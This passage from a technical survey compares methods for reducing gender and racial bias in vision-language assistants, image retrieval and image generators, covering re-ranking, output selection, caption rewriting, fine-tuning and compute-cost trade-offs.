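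A plain average illustrates the logic most simply. For one picture of a legal secretary, an unmodified assistant gave the correct occupation a probability of 93.7%, but only 77.3% for a version with the person's gender changed. If steering could turn each version exactly into the other, both pictures would yield the same two predictions and the same average, 85.5%. In practice, the method gave 75.5% for the original and 82.2% for the edited version, which reduced the gap from 16.4 to 6.6 points and reversed its direction.

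The researchers tested the method on the ten most biased occupation pairs from GenderBias-VL. The last column averages MMBench accuracy over the three assistants.

| Method | Bias, LLaVA-1.5 | Bias, Qwen3-VL | Bias, InternVL2 | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23.2% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 76.5% |
| Ask it to remove bias from its answer | 24.4% | 13.8% | 18.9% | 76.4% |
| Ask it to explain possible biases first | 13.6% | 7.4% | 14.2% | 67.6% |
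| Projection of visual vectors | 22.4% | 15.5% | 16.0% | 76.2% |
| Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding | 7.9% | 4.1% | 9.1% | 75.5% |

Projection, which often works for image search, had almost no effect here. Asking for an explanation helped more but could make the correct answer much less likely. In the legal secretary example, it narrowed the gap to 9.7 points by cutting the probability of the correct occupation to 15.7% for one version of the picture and 6.0% for the other. The ensemble avoids this, but it has to process a version of the picture for every group, or four for the racial groups in the paper.

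### Whether fine-tuning still leads

These results weaken the case for fine-tuning as the default. Girrbach and colleagues' LoRA fine-tuning lowered MMBench scores by about 10% on average, while GGSS and Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding greatly reduced bias with little loss of general ability. But the studies used different tests and mostly different assistants, so these figures are not enough to rank the methods.

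Only An and colleagues compare their method directly with Girrbach and colleagues' remedies. They report that DebiasLens has the best trade-off, but a better trade-off does not necessarily mean less bias. On InternVL2-8B, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the differences on skills and occupations, whereas DebiasLens removed at most half of the overall disproportion. Fine-tuning therefore remains the stronger correction on that assistant, though steering is gentler. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their comparison because its strength cannot be adjusted during use.

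### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The evidence that fairness instructions reduce bias is poor. They barely helped in Girrbach and colleagues' tests, and a debiasing prompt raised Llama's bias from 30.2% to 39.2% in the *DSO* experiments. Sun and colleagues found that an instruction increased one measure of racial bias by 85% on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. Results were better for stories about the people in a picture. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) reports that fairness instructions and self-revision reduced bias in the characters' profiles and in the framing of the story, but had less effect on which characters act and which express emotion.

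Examples in the prompt can also introduce bias. In-context learning means placing a few solved examples, such as pictures with captions, before the picture the assistant has to describe. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six assistants up to eight examples showing only men, only women, equal numbers of each or a random selection. They then subtracted the error rate for pictures of women from the error rate for pictures of men. For captions, an error means naming the wrong gender or both genders.

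Showing an assistant examples of one gender mainly increased its errors on the other. The effect was largest when the assistant completed a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". In scenes with two people, Qwen-VL made errors on 85.5% of the women after eight male examples and on 9.7% after eight female ones. In scenes with one person, eight female examples changed MiniCPM-o 2.6's gender gap from −27.5 points (a bias against women) to +27.2 (a bias against men).

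The effect was much smaller in captions and absent in visual question answering, where the answers seldom involve gendered words. Choosing the examples most similar to the new picture did not help. The pool of captioned pictures was two-thirds male, so the selected examples were mostly male too. Balancing the pool removed only part of the resulting bias.

Replacing the example photographs with generated pictures, while keeping their captions, reduced the gap for three of four assistants, each time by less than one point. The assistants also mentioned gender less often, which could itself shrink the gap because a caption that says "person" counts as correct. Xiang and colleagues therefore checked the captions that did mention gender, and the gap was smaller there too.

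Caption-quality scores barely reflected any of these changes. The table shows results for Phi-3.5-Vision on everyday photographs. BLEU-4 measures word overlap with human-written captions. A negative gap means more errors on women.

| Examples in the prompt | BLEU-4 | CLIPScore | Error gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 33.1 | −0.09 |
| Eight, men only | 35.8 | 32.0 | −1.88 |
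| Eight, women only | 36.4 | 31.7 | +2.14 |
| Eight, balanced | 36.5 | 32.0 | −0.75 |

Adding eight male examples nearly doubled BLEU-4, mostly by making the captions shorter and closer in style to the reference captions. It also increased the gap about twentyfold, so a developer who chose prompts by BLEU-4 would have picked the more biased version.

CLIPScore is insensitive partly because it averages over all captions. If an extra 2% of captions named the wrong gender and each lost three points, the average would fall by only 0.06 points. The shifts in captioning were also small, and the dramatic ones occurred in the pronoun task, where there was no caption to score. CLIPScore might therefore still detect a very large bias, but a stable quality score is not evidence that a prompt intervention is fair. Judging fairness requires separate error rates for each group and the share of answers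 that mention gender.

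## Selecting, re-ranking and editing outputs

Post-generation interventions change which results the user sees or edit the results themselves. In image search, for example, software can select from CLIP's ranked results for "engineer" so that the page shows equal numbers of men and women.

### Why a neutral query can return skewed results

Projection tries to make the query embedding neutral. Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* that even a perfectly neutral embedding would not balance the results. If an image's similarity to the query is unrelated to gender, the top-ranked images have about the same gender mix as the whole collection. In a collection where 70% of the images show men, a neutral search for "engineer" returns about 70 images of men in the first 100 results.

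They measure skew by the difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by the number of results K and averaged over queries:

AbsBias@K = average of |men − women| / K

If every result shows a man or a woman, the skew equals 1 − F. Pictures with no clear gender lower the skew, so a page with 60 such pictures, 30 of men and 10 of women has a skew of only 0.2.

Kong and colleagues tested the argument with MI-clip, an earlier method that deletes the coordinates most informative about gender. They used a collection of the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations. MI-clip removed most of the correlation between gender and similarity, but the skew for most occupations stayed near 0.4, which they report as the skew of the collection itself. This figure is inconsistent with the paper's ratio of 61 men to 49 women, which gives a skew of 0.11. The argument still holds for any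 unbalanced collection.

Some fairness measures hide this problem. Zhao and colleagues compare each group's share of the top 100 with its share of the collection, so a top 100 with 70 men counts as unskewed if the collection is 70% men.

### Post-hoc Bias Mitigation

Kong and colleagues' remedy, Post-hoc Bias Mitigation (PBM), balances the page directly:

1. Label every image in the collection as showing a man, a woman or neither. The last label covers cartoons and people whose faces are hidden.
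2. Rank the images within each group by their similarity to the query.
3. Average the scores of the best remaining man and the best remaining woman, and compare this with the score of the best remaining neutral image.
4. Add the pair if its average is higher. Otherwise add the neutral image. Repeat until the page is full.

Suppose the best image of a man scores 0.31, the best image of a woman 0.27 and the best neutral image 0.28. The man and woman average 0.29, which is higher than 0.28, so both of their images go into the results first. If the next image of a man scores 0.30 and the next image of a woman 0.24, their average is 0.27, so the neutral image goes in before them.

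The labels can come from a small trained classifier or from CLIP, given phrases such as "male engineer" and "female engineer". The table shows results for the 45 occupations and for a second collection of 96 occupations, labelled by gender and by fair or dark skin. Recall is the percentage of pictures of the right occupation that appear in the first 100 results.

| Method | Gender skew, 45 jobs | Recall | Gender skew, 96 jobs | Recall | Skin-tone skew, 96 jobs | Recall |
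|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.623 | 58.3 | 0.357 | 46.2 | 0.500 | 46.2 |
| MI-clip | 0.377 | 47.0 | 0.254 | 42.2 | 0.410 | 42.3 |
| PBM, labels from CLIP | 0.056 | 46.1 | 0.044 | 42.5 | 0.257 | 36.0 |
| PBM, trained classifier | 0.140 | 50.3 | 0.117 | 42.1 | 0.096 | 37.9 |
| PBM, true labels | 0 | 49.1 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 | 41.3 |

PBM reduced gender skew far more than MI-clip, with a similar loss of recall. The remaining skew comes from wrong labels, since it disappears when the labels are correct. CLIP's labels worked better for gender and the trained classifier's for skin tone, so an operator needs to test the labels separately for each attribute.

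Some loss of recall is unavoidable. If 90 of the 100 pictures of engineers show men, a page with 50 men and 50 women can contain at most 60 of those pictures. The other 40 places go to pictures of women in other occupations, some of whom may not look like engineers.

Retrieval accuracy suffers most when someone is looking for one particular photograph. On the captioned photographs of Flickr30K, PBM reduced skew over the first ten results from 0.359 to 0.164, and the right photograph was among those ten 92.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% before. But that photograph came first only 41.2% of the time, down from 67.2%. When the number of results is odd, PBM picks the gender of the unpaired result at random, which probably explains that drop.

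PBM also treats every query as neutral. Half of the results showing people in a search for "male doctor" would show women, so PBM needs the same check for explicit requests as prompt rewriting does.

### Several attributes at once

A page of results can be balanced by gender and by race and still leave out whole groups. If 25 of 50 results show white men and the other 25 show Black women, gender and race are each split evenly, but no white women or Black men appear.

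Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, propose a measure that can detect this:

MPR = max over c in C of |average of c over the results − average of c over a reference set|

The reference set has the desired group shares, and C is a collection of functions that describe people. One function might equal 1 for Black men and 0 for everyone else. In the example, its average is 0 over the results and 0.25 over a balanced reference set, so the MPR is at least 0.25. If C contained only "is a man" and "is Black", the MPR would be 0. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) applies the same measure to generated pictures.

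Their search method, MOPR, starts with the most similar images and finds the function in C with the largest gap. If the gap exceeds a chosen limit, MOPR adds a constraint on that function and looks for the set of images with the highest total similarity that satisfies every constraint so far. It repeats this until no gap exceeds the limit or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Oesterling and colleagues ran ten occupation queries on UTKFace and returned 50 faces for each. The target was equal shares, so each combination of the two genders and five racial categories should make up 10% of the results. They also tested maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which adds images one at a time and favours those that look unlike those already chosen.

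| Method | Men | White | "Other" race | Smallest combination | Largest combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar images | 67.8% | 38.4% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 21.2% |
| MMR | 64.6% | 45.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 28.8% |
| PBM | 58.6% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 19.8% |
| MOPR, linear functions | 50.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| MOPR, decision trees | 50.4% | 21.6% | 18.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% |

MMR increased the share of white people in the results, so visual variety is a poor substitute for demographic variety. PBM did not change the racial balance, as expected, but it did not equalise gender either. It would have done so with correct labels, so either its gender predictions were poor or the setting chosen for the comparison applied the balancing only part of the time.

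The linear version balances the gender totals and the race totals exactly, but not the combined groups, which Oesterling and colleagues also describe as perfectly balanced. Asian men made up 13% of the results and Asian women 7%. A linear function adds separate contributions from gender and race, so it cannot adjust for a specific combination of the two. Decision trees, which can, brought the combinations closer to 10% but made the totals slightly uneven.

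The linear version kept 90.5% of the original similarity to the query, compared with 94.2% for PBM and 80.5% for MMR. MOPR took 0.5 to 4.2 seconds per query, depending on the solver and number of rounds, while MMR took 267 seconds. More attributes make the task harder, since two genders, five races and nine age bands give 90 combinations for 50 places.

Newer re-rankers offer little demographic evidence. *MS-DPPs* (2025) describes the general problem as choosing the set of results Y that maximises

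(1 − θ) × total relevance of Y + θ × diversity of Y

where θ sets the importance of diversity. Sharma and Singh (2026), in *MASCOT*, tested re-rankers on the time and place of photographs. When the task was to make results less varied in both respects, recall with the MS-DPP method fell from 0.974 to 0.493, while their own method kept it at 0.941. Combined constraints can therefore be expensive under one algorithm and cheap under another, but neither result concerns gender or race.

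*MASS* (2025) re-orders the top 20 candidates with a matching score that relies less on language patterns. In its gender test, the captions it retrieved for pictures had more balanced gender words than the baselines' captions. However, a method that only re-orders a shortlist cannot add candidates that the first search left out. Better relevance judgements cannot replace explicit balancing either. In experiments with search re-rankers, *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) found that even near-perfect relevance predictions did not make results much fairer.

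### Generating a surplus and selecting from it

The same idea works for image generators. The operator requests more pictures than the user needs, labels the people in them and keeps a balanced set. This requires no access to the model's internals and no change to the prompt.

The cost depends on how rare the scarcest group is. If each picture independently shows that group with probability p, collecting r pictures of it takes on average

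N = r / p

Fu and colleagues measured a minority share of about one in twelve on Stable Diffusion 3. If one image in twelve shows a woman, getting four women takes 4 × 12 = 48 images, so a balanced set of eight requires generating six times as many images as a set of eight without selection. For two groups with equal target shares, this multiple is roughly 1/F when the skew is strong. Unmodified FLUX.1-dev has a gender score of F = 0.084, which gives a multiple of about twelve. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men in only 0.7% of its pictures of nurses, and at that rate getting four men would take about 570 images.

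An operator should plan to generate more images than the average. A fixed batch of 48 contains fewer than four women 42% of the time, and a 95% chance of getting at least four requires 91 images. Generating images until the set is complete avoids the surplus but makes the waiting time unpredictable.

Selection requires generating far fewer images if the prompts are changed first. In Fu and colleagues' test, adding group terms to the prompts raised the minority gender's share to about 37%. At that rate, getting a balanced set of eight takes about 12 generated images on average.

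Selection makes classifier errors more damaging because it concentrates them in the scarce group. If one picture in twelve shows a woman, and the classifier recognises every woman but labels 4% of men as women, 31% of the pictures labelled "woman" would show men. A set of eight pictures labelled as half men and half women would contain, on average, about five men and three women.

Selection can also make one group's images look better than another's. From a batch of 48, the operator has to keep nearly every woman but can choose among about 44 men. Software that picks the best-looking images from each group would then show polished images of men beside largely unselected images of women. Choosing the men at random avoids this.

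Generating extra images to select from doesn't help if the generator never draws a group. A test batch cannot confirm that a group is absent, but it gives a lower limit on the number of images needed. If 100 images contain no women, the true share could still be about 3%, and getting four women would then take more than 130 images. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, note that images for one prompt often cover only a few distinct types, and they address this with further training.

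Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) found the same limit in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*. They asked the commercial system GLM-4 for sequences of up to 80 pictures of successful people, each different from the last. Taking demographic group, gender, occupation and body size two at a time, they measured what share of the possible combinations appeared. That share stayed below 40%, and in all but one sequence it had largely stopped growing after 25 images.

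Selecting by gender also leaves clothing and settings as the generator produced them. If most of its female CEOs stand at a reception desk, most of the women in the balanced set will too. The operator could also select for setting, but this multiplies the number of images needed. If only half of the women appear in an executive office, the operator would need to generate 96 images instead of 48.

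These figures are calculated, not measured on a working system. *PopAlign* (2024) describes the closest published procedure, which it proposes for building training data. The procedure starts with a set of images, replaces a random one with a new sample, and keeps the replacement only if it brings the set closer to the target. A person can judge this instead of a classifier, so the procedure can cover attributes that classifiers handle badly, such as non-binary gender.

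*FairRAG* (2024) saves computation by selecting photographs before generating any images, since retrieving a photograph takes much less computation than generating an image. It retrieves more reference photographs than it will use, samples them evenly by predicted age, gender and skin tone, and guides the generator with the balanced selection. However, balancing the generator's inputs cannot ensure that its outputs are balanced.

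### Monitors that keep a running count

A monitor watches the pictures a service produces over time and intervenes only when one group has been absent for too long. Cheng and colleagues set a deadline β for each group, the largest number of relevant pictures that may pass before the group appears again. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model checks whether a request concerns the monitored subject, such as business leaders, and whether it already names a group. If it is off the subject or names a group, the generator handles it normally and the counters do not change.
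2. If the deadlines are still distant, the generator receives the prompt as written. If k groups have only k pictures left, the system picks one of them at random and adds an instruction to show it.
3. The user receives the picture.
4. A vision model identifies the group in the picture. The system resets that group's counter to β and subtracts 1 from the others.

Their example has four groups and a β of 50. The generator draws 47 Asian business leaders in a row, which leaves the other three counters at 3. The system then adds "Caucasian" to the next prompt, "Latino" to the second, and the last group to the third.

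The monitor labels a picture without changing or withholding it, and the correction goes into a later prompt. The method is therefore a prompt intervention that uses feedback from the pictures, and it depends on the generator following the added words.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. With k groups and the same deadline β for each, every group must make up at least 1/β of the pictures in the long run. The fairness score could then be as low as

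F = k / β

In the example this is 4/50 = 0.08, because the rule permits 94% Asian business leaders and 2% from each other group. An operator who wants F to stay above 0.5 with four groups must set β below 8. At β = 4 the system rotates through the groups. Short deadlines therefore give better balance but alter more prompts, and Cheng and colleagues want to alter as few as possible.

The count covers everyone who uses the service, so results can be balanced over a thousand requests but not for any one person. Someone who asks for four business leaders early in the cycle may receive four Asian men, while a later user's picture depends on what earlier users received.

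Cheng and colleagues report useful measurements of skew without the monitor. With both ChatGPT using DALL·E 3 and GLM-4, each gender typically appeared at least once in every five images of a successful business leader, but women could be absent for 13 to 20 images when the subject was a poor person. A monitor therefore needs separate counters for each subject. Their only published evidence that enforcement works is one row of GLM-4 images of overweight people, which looks more varied than the row generated without enforcement.

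### Editing the finished picture

Editing changes the apparent group of the person in an existing picture. For example, after labelling a set of eight pictures, the software would pick some of the pictures of men at random, send them to an editing model with an instruction such as "make this person a woman", and check the results.

Editing should take much less computing than generating a surplus. If one in twelve generated images shows a woman, a set of eight needs about three edits on average to reach four women. If an edit takes as much computing as a new image, generating and editing the set is equivalent to generating about 11 images, compared with an average of 48 to get four women without editing. Editing can also add a group that the generator never draws, if the editing model can draw it.

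The edited pictures in the GenderBias-VL and FOCUS test sets show that such edits are feasible. Both projects used these pictures to test assistants, not to correct a generator, so they do not show how often automatic edits in a product would fail or alter something else.

Changing only the face leaves the clothes, pose and room as the generator drew them for someone else, which may preserve a stereotype or produce an odd combination. The hands and neck also have to match the new face. Generators already produce mismatched skin tones without editing, and Smith and colleagues cite pictures with white torsos and Black limbs. Their survey groups corrections into prompt changes, fine-tuning, embedding edits and guidance during denoising, with no category for editing or selecting finished pictures.

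### Rewriting captions

Text is easier to edit than images. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) presents LIBRA, a separate model that takes an image and its caption and writes a corrected caption. It targets two kinds of error. The captioning model may infer a person's gender from the scene, for example by calling a girl on a skateboard a boy, or infer other details from the person's gender, for example by describing a man as wearing a suit when he isn't.

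Hirota and colleagues trained LIBRA to recover an accurate caption from the image and a deliberately corrupted version of the caption. To corrupt captions, they swapped the gender word where the rest of the caption suggested the other gender. They also used a language model to replace 15% of the words and kept the versions that made the person's gender easier to guess from the remaining text. This method requires training LIBRA but not retraining the captioner.

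The table shows five of the nine captioners tested. Gender errors are the percentage of captions that name the wrong gender. Stereotyping is how much more a caption's other words reveal about gender than those in human captions do, so negative values mean less stereotyping than in human captions. CIDEr measures overlap with human captions.

| Captioner | Gender errors | With LIBRA | Stereotyping | With LIBRA | CIDEr | With LIBRA |
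|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 23.6 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| UpDn | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 115.1 | 110.1 |
| ClipCap | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | −1.5 | 103.7 | 100.6 |
| OSCAR | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 119.8 | 113.1 |
| GRIT | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 123.3 | 116.8 |

With LIBRA, stereotyping fell for all nine captioners. Gender errors fell for seven but rose for OSCAR and GRIT, which had made the fewest without it. All nine ended up with gender error rates between 3.9% and 5.7%, whatever their original rates. LIBRA seems to largely replace the captioner's gender predictions with its own, which reduces errors only when the captioner's are less accurate.

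Hirota and colleagues found that many of the new errors came from images where the person's gender was hard to see. OSCAR had predicted "man" from a skateboard and happened to be right, while LIBRA produced "girl". A rewriter that used "person" in such cases would avoid both the stereotype and the error.

CIDEr fell for six of the nine captioners, though part of the drop reflects bias in the human captions. In one example, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing" in a caption about a man in front of a truck. Both words fit the picture, but annotators use "posing" mostly for women, and the caption's BLEU-4 score dropped from 79.6 to 47.5. CLIPScore, which uses no human captions, rose slightly in that example and changed by less than one point for OSCAR and GRIT.

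By contrast, a general-purpose caption editor raised OSCAR's stereotyping score from 2.4 to 5.7, so LIBRA's training on deliberately biased captions seems to matter. But all nine captioners date from 2023 or earlier. A current assistant that names gender more accurately than LIBRA would probably make more gender errors after LIBRA rewrote its captions, even if the captions became less stereotyped.

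## Fine-tuning compared on cost and flexibility

Corrections that leave a generator's weights unchanged usually add some computation to every request. Fine-tuning requires computation beforehand, but the corrected model then runs about as fast as the original. Which approach costs less depends on how many images the operator needs and how often the bias-correction target changes.

### Training towards a chosen distribution

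Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the group shares of its own pictures. For gender, each training step works as follows:

1. Generate 24 pictures for one occupation.
2. Let a classifier estimate how likely each face is to be a woman's.
3. Draw 24 target genders at random from the desired distribution, and assign them to the pictures in whichever way requires the least change.
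4. Average over all possible draws. This gives each picture i a target gender y_i and a confidence c_i, the share of draws in which the picture receives that gender.
5. Adjust the weights so that the faces match their targets, skipping any picture with a confidence below 0.8.

The loss for N pictures is

L_align = (1/N) Σ [c_i ≥ 0.8] × (−log p_i(y_i))

where p_i(y_i) is the classifier's probability for the target gender, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. With equal shares as the target, the ten most female-looking of the 24 pictures get a female target, the ten most male-looking get a male one, and the four in between get none. If all 24 pictures show men, training therefore pushes the ten least male-looking ones towards "female".

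Two further terms limit side effects. One keeps each image similar to what the original model generates from the same noise, and the other keeps faces close to photographs of real people.

The loss depends on the finished picture, so training has to trace its effect back through about 20 denoising steps. The exact calculation multiplies the effects of successive steps together, and the result becomes so large and erratic that a trial run made no progress in 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues drop these products and add up each step's own contribution:

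adjusted gradient of z₀ = −Σ ∂ε_t/∂θ

Here z₀ is the final latent, θ stands for the weights and ε_t is the noise predicted at step t.

Training adjusts a low-rank adapter (LoRA) in the text encoder. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

A 768-by-768 matrix holds about 590,000 numbers. The main experiments use a rank of 50, so B has 50 columns and A has 50 rows, and training adjusts only 76,800 numbers.

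The method fine-tunes on prompts for 1,000 occupations and also needs labelled face photographs to train the classifiers. Each run took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or 384 GPU-hours. The table shows the results for 50 other occupations. The gap is the average difference between the shares of any two groups, so for gender it equals 1 − F. Race has four broad categories here.

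| Correction | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap for gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

These are large improvements, and prompt fidelity did not fall. Correcting race alone made the gender skew slightly worse, so an operator who wants to reduce both biases should train on both. The gender gap fell less, from 0.60 to 0.32, on 40 prompts with more varied wording, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting."

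Shen and colleagues also trained five artificial tokens at the start of the prompt, which reduced the gender gap to 0.24, almost as much as the text-encoder adapter did. This leaves the generator's weights fixed, so it is an inference-time intervention that needs heavy training beforehand. Training the U-Net instead reduced the gap to 0.22 but could spoil skin texture. It also produced some faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but people would see as the other, so part of the measured improvement was false.

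### Solving for new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes UCE, which replaces gradient training with a formula. It edits the matrices that pass the prompt's embeddings into the cross-attention layers. Let W₀ be one of these matrices, c_i the embeddings to correct, v_i the outputs they should produce, and p_j the embeddings whose outputs should stay as they are. The method looks for the matrix W that minimises

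Σ ‖Wc_i − v_i‖² + Σ ‖Wp_j − W₀p_j‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (Σ v_i c_iᵀ + Σ W₀ p_j p_jᵀ)(Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ p_j p_jᵀ)⁻¹

To correct "CEO", UCE sets v_i to W₀'s output for "CEO" with some of "woman" mixed in. The right amount differs between occupations, so UCE generates test pictures, adjusts the amount and solves again. Once an occupation is balanced, UCE adds it to the protected list, because correcting the next one could otherwise undo the change.

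UCE reduced bias for most of the 36 professions in its paper's own test. The reduction was much smaller in Shen and colleagues' comparison, where the gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.59.

The protected list is a practical weakness. *MIST* (2024) points out that correcting a single profession, such as firefighter, involved listing 225 others to preserve, which is hard to do by hand. It instead edits how the cross-attention layers respond to the marker that ends the prompt, to disturb fewer other concepts.

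### Cheaper training

*LightFair* (2025) also trains a rank-50 adapter in the text encoder, but its loss uses only embeddings, so training does not have to trace anything back through the denoising steps. For each group, the method generates 50 pictures and averages their CLIP embeddings into a centre m_g. If e is the embedding of the neutral prompt, s_g = cos(e, m_g) and s̄ is the average of s_g over the k groups, the main term is

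ℓ = √((1/k) Σ (s_g − s̄)²)

If the prompt "CEO" has a similarity of 0.28 to the pictures of men and 0.22 to those of women, then ℓ = 0.03. Training reduces ℓ towards zero, where the prompt is equally similar to both. Other terms preserve the prompt's meaning and make each group's pictures match their prompts equally well.

The paper proves that equal distances give equal group shares, but only under assumptions that real generators may not meet. On FLUX.1-dev, images of carpenters and nurses switched gender at off-centre points, which is evidence against those assumptions. The results also fell short of equal shares in a test on six occupations, where the gender split was still roughly 65–35 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 67–33 on version 2.1. On a version with a transformer in place of the U-Net, the gender gap hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.29.

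On a single RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, one training iteration took 2.4 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for Shen and colleagues' method. These times probably leave out some of the work, because generating just one picture with 40 denoising steps takes 2.5 seconds at the reported 0.063 seconds per step, and the published algorithm generates 50 pictures per group in each of 160 rounds. For two gender groups, that makes 16,000 pictures per occupation, which would take about 11 hours at this rate, or less if the pictures were generated in batches.

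*LightFair*'s comparison also overstates how many parameters UCE changes. It lists 860 million, the size of the entire U-Net, but UCE changes only some of the U-Net's cross-attention matrices.

Bias-neuron tuning, a 2025 method by Fan Qi and colleagues, trains only a small part of the generator, which Chen and colleagues describe as the neurons most sensitive to bias. They call this fine-tuning costly but give no training time. In their tests, it reduced skew only modestly.

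### Time added to each image

Chen and colleagues measured how much time four inference-time methods add to image generation with Stable Diffusion 3. Fair Diffusion added 6.0 seconds, FairImagen 3.2, Weak Guidance 0.17 and their own method, FairFlow, 0.06. Chen and colleagues do not name the GPU or say whether the times are for one image or a batch, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

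Chen and colleagues describe their version of Fair Diffusion as appending instructions to the prompt, which should take almost no time and so doesn't explain its slow result. The original guidance method would explain the delay better, because it needs four noise predictions per denoising step instead of two. Consistent with this, *LightFair* reports 0.118 seconds per step for Fair Diffusion and 0.063 for its own fine-tuned model. FairImagen was also slow, but its main operation is a matrix multiplication, so most of its 3.2 seconds may be set-up whose result an operator could store and reuse.

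Prompt rewriting adds a call to a language model. Nizam and Davis's system, which queries GPT-4o for group statistics, took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for each new prompt. If the prompt is used to generate eight images, that is at most 0.06 seconds per image, about the same as FairFlow.

Generating surplus images and selecting from them takes far longer. If one image in twelve shows a woman, a balanced set of eight requires generating 48 images on average, or five extra for each one kept. Kim, Kim and Baik measured 3.2 seconds per image for unmodified generation, so this adds 16 seconds per image kept. Adding group terms to the prompts first cuts the extra time to about 1.6 seconds. Text Embedding Steering, which runs gradient descent for every image, added 34 seconds in their test.

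### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Let T be the computing time for fine-tuning, P the preparation time for the inference-time method and s the seconds it adds to each image. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

N = (T − P) / s

images. Shen and colleagues' 384 GPU-hours are about 1.38 million GPU-seconds. The table uses this value for T, sets P to zero and assumes that the published times are per image.

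| Method | Added seconds per image | Break-even number of images | Time to break even at 10,000 images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Embedding Steering | 34.1 | 41,000 | 4 days |
| Generating a surplus | 16 | 86,000 | 9 days |
| Fair Diffusion | 6.002 | 230,000 | 23 days |
| FairImagen | 3.240 | 427,000 | 43 days |
| Weak Guidance | 0.166 | 8.3 million | 2.3 years |
| FairFlow | 0.056 | 24.7 million | 6.8 years |

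Fine-tuning soon uses less total compute than the slow methods. It uses less than Weak Guidance or FairFlow only if a service generates very many images or keeps the same target for years. Each new target or generator requires another training run, so an operator who changes the target four times must train five times and generate about five times as many images before fine-tuning saves compute.

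These are rough estimates because the training and timing figures come from different generators and possibly different hardware. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 would probably take longer than fine-tuning the smaller version 1.5, which would raise every number in the table. If Chen and colleagues' times are for batches of six, the break-even points for their four methods are six times as high. FairFlow's own training reduces N, as any preparation time does.

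The break-even point falls considerably if fine-tuning takes less compute. If 11 hours on one GPU were enough, as in the estimate for LightFair, it would be about 240,000 images against Weak Guidance and 710,000 against FairFlow. Some users do not need to train anything, because Shen and colleagues have published their adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 384 GPU-hours would cost $768, which a company could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

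Smith and colleagues nevertheless write that fine-tuning and embedding manipulation "incur prohibitive computational costs". This is mostly wrong for embedding methods. Their examples include methods that train extra modules or tokens, but also Chuang and colleagues' projection, which has a closed-form solution. Weak Guidance, which also edits the embedding, added only 0.17 seconds. Text Embedding Steering is the only embedding method here that could require too much computation per image for an ordinary service.

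One measurement supports them. *LightFair* reports 0.087 seconds per denoising step for Chuang and colleagues' projection on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 0.057 for its own model. This difference is surprising because the projection happens only once, before the first step. Even if the difference is real, it adds only 1.2 seconds to a 40-step image.

Smith and colleagues also say that steering during denoising greatly slows generation because it requires extra gradient calculations. This claim is reasonable for methods that compute gradients at every step, such as distribution guidance. FairFlow avoids the delay by computing its vectors in advance.

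### Access to the model

A fast method doesn't help someone who lacks the access it requires. Users of a commercial generator can often only send a prompt and receive an image, while the company that runs it can use any of the methods below.

| Approach | Preparation | Access required | How to change the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Instructions for a language model | The prompt | Change the quota |
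| Selecting outputs | An attribute classifier | The finished pictures | Change the quota |
| Sampling group vectors in the embedding | A few phrases to encode | The text embeddings | Change how often each vector applies |
| Steering during denoising | Ranges from none to trained vectors | Noise predictions or activations | Change the sampling odds |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to days of computing | The weights | Usually train again |

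Fu and colleagues mark post-hoc editing, the category in which they place FairImagen, as "black-box compatible" in a table. This is misleading because FairImagen needs a customised Stable Diffusion pipeline that accepts edited embeddings, which a text-only service does not. The label is accurate in a weaker sense, since FairImagen treats the image network as a black box and never changes its weights. The label also fits the filtering of finished pictures, which Fu and colleagues place in the same category.

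### Changing the target or adding an attribute

Methods that sample a group for each image are the easiest to adjust, because the operator only has to change the sampling probabilities. Shen and colleagues' method also accepts any target, but the target is part of the training loss, so changing it requires fine-tuning again.

They showed this by training for 25% older people in every occupation while balancing gender and race. The average share of older people changed little, from 20.2% to 24.8%, but the share became much more even across occupations. The original model, for example, drew only older people as senators. Adding age also required a stronger loss that controlled age within each combination of gender and race. Otherwise the model could have met its targets by making the young people white women and the older people Black men.

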